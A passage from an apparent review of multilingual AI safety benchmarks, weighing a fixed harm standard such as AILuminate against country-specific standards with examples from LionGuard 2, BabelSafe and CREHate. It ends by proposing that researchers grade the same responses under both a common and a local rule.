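The main argument for a fixed standard is that rates are comparable only if the same answer would get the same label in every language. A fixed standard also avoids treating every local rule as a good one. Jiang and colleagues, who favour adapting moderation to each country, warn that wide acceptance doesn't make a value right, noting that some places accept death sentences for LGBTQ people. Under a strictly local standard, a model that refused to criticize a government would count as safer wherever the law forbids such criticism. The Chinese standard used for the DeepSeek tests, for example, counts violations of core socialist values as a hazard.

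Sabadin and colleagues give another reason to think a common standard could work. They argue that harmful acts, such as demanding money or asking a child to keep a secret, occur in every language even though the words differ. A standard that describes acts should therefore translate better than one that lists words. They have not tested this hypothesis because suitable test sets do not yet exist for those harms.

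Many local harms also don't need a local standard. For example, stealing a South Korean tenant's *jeonse* deposit is fraud under AILuminate's rules as well. To test whether a model will help with it, a benchmark needs prompts written by people who know how such frauds work and graders who can recognize when a response would be useful to a fraudster.

The most serious objection to a fixed standard is that it comes from a particular place, in AILuminate's case the United States, and may have no category for harms that people suffer elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own survey, which asked people in eight countries to rate harms taken from platforms' rules. Respondents could rate an item as unimportant but couldn't add one that was missing. A fixed standard can therefore allow precise comparisons while still leaving out some harms.

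Local standards are meant to correct this, and sometimes they work well. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a safety filter with harm categories specific to Singapore and training data in the local mix of languages. It outperformed commercial moderation tools across 17 benchmarks. Results like these matter more to a company that serves only Singapore than a comparison with France does.

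A prompt's language does not identify the user's country, which is a problem for multilingual benchmarks. BabelSafe separates French in France from French in Canada, but it uses Saudi Arabia's rules for Arabic, Spain's for Spanish and Brazil's for Portuguese, so a Mexican or Egyptian user would get another country's standard. The disagreements in CREHate show that English has the same problem. Unless a prompt includes the user's location, neither the model nor the grader can determine which local standard applies.

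Even within one country, it isn't clear whose view of harm should count. One CREHate post from Singapore complains about the attitude of Malays, who are a minority there. Most annotators in Australia and the United Kingdom called it hateful, but most of those in Singapore did not. A local standard set by majority vote could leave out the people a hate speech rule is supposed to protect. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues that no universal boundary can work, because harm depends on personal experience. Ordinary posts about babies, for example, can be painful for someone who has lost a pregnancy. That may be a good reason to let people adjust what they see, but a separate standard for each person would leave nothing to compare between languages.

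Researchers can grade the same responses twice, once under a common rule and once under the law or custom of a stated country, because they apply the labels after the model has answered. In the cannabis example, the gap between French and English is 20 points under the common rule and zero under local law, so the whole gap comes from the choice of standard. For a request about nerve gas, the two labels would almost always be the same. The Aya set's global and local tags provide some of this information, but they classify the harm in the prompt and do not record how two countries would judge the same answer.
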